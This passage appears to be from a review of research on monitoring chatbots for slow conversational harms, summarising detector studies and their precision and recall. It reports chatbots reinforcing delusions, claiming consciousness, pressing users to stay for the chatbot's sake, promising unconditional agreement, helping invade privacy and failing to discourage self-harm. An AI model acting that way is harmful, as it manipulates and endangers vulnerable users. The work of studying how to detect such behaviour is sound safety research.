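Some slow harms involve no instructions and no attacker. Over weeks of conversation, a chatbot may reinforce a user's delusions, or make the user so dependent on it that their other relationships deteriorate. No single tool call completes the harm. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes conversations that seem to have begun as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into real delusional belief, so any point chosen as the onset looks arbitrary. It also argues that evaluations should test whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful message. If recovery is possible, an alarm is still useful when it comes late.

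*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, gives the clearest figure for recall. It tests for eight chatbot behaviours that could contribute to harm, because detecting the harm itself would require facts about the user that a monitor doesn't have. In four of these behaviours, the chatbot claims consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it presses the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

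The researchers had a language model generate prompts designed to provoke these behaviours and collected 47,062 responses, which language models also labelled. One human annotator checked 644 of them. The best detector was a cascade of a simple classifier and a language model, which counted a behaviour as present only if both agreed. Measured against the human labels on responses held back for testing, its precision was 86% and its recall 76%, averaged over the eight behaviours. The language model alone had higher recall (78%) but lower precision (80%), and the cascade made 73% fewer calls to it.

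Missing a quarter of single instances matters less when a behaviour keeps recurring. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing three instances in a row would be about 1.4%. They probably aren't independent, because a chatbot tends to repeat itself in similar words.

Akpinar and colleagues also ran the cascade on 705 conversations from people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. When the cascade detected a behaviour in one response, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to detect the same behaviour in the next, depending on the behaviour. A monitor could therefore look for repetition and ignore isolated cases. But nobody had labelled these conversations for the eight behaviours, so there is no recall figure for this test. The researchers also say that nobody has yet shown which patterns predict harm to users.

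In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 real conversations donated by users of two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. Annotators marked 14 signs of emotional overreliance in what the users wrote, such as letting the AI decide whether their feelings were justified. For 12 of the 14 signs, at least one language-model set-up met the researchers' standard for detection, an F1 of at least 0.70. Recall was zero for the two rarest signs. The researchers report the best of many set-ups for each sign, which inflates the results. The detectors could also read up to five messages after the one being judged, which a live monitor can't do.

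Signs of overreliance would be hard to act on because they are much more common than visible harm. At least one sign appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations, but the annotators found visible harm in only about 12. A detector that identified these signs perfectly and raised an alarm at any of them would therefore be right about visible harm at most about one time in six. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring and compounding patterns instead.

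Older safeguards largely ignore this kind of harm. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to look for unhealthy emotional dynamics in chatbots' replies. The model caught 59% of the replies a clinician had judged inappropriate and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Llama Guard 4, given the same task, caught none of the inappropriate replies. Each test conversation had only one message and one reply, so the study didn't test whether the model would detect a gradual change.

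Short tests may also make the chatbots look safer than they are. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and tested how newer models would write the next reply. Adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user mentioned suicide from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers scored the replies with a language model that had agreed with human labels 78% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. None of these studies measured whether an alarm would have come before the user was harmed.
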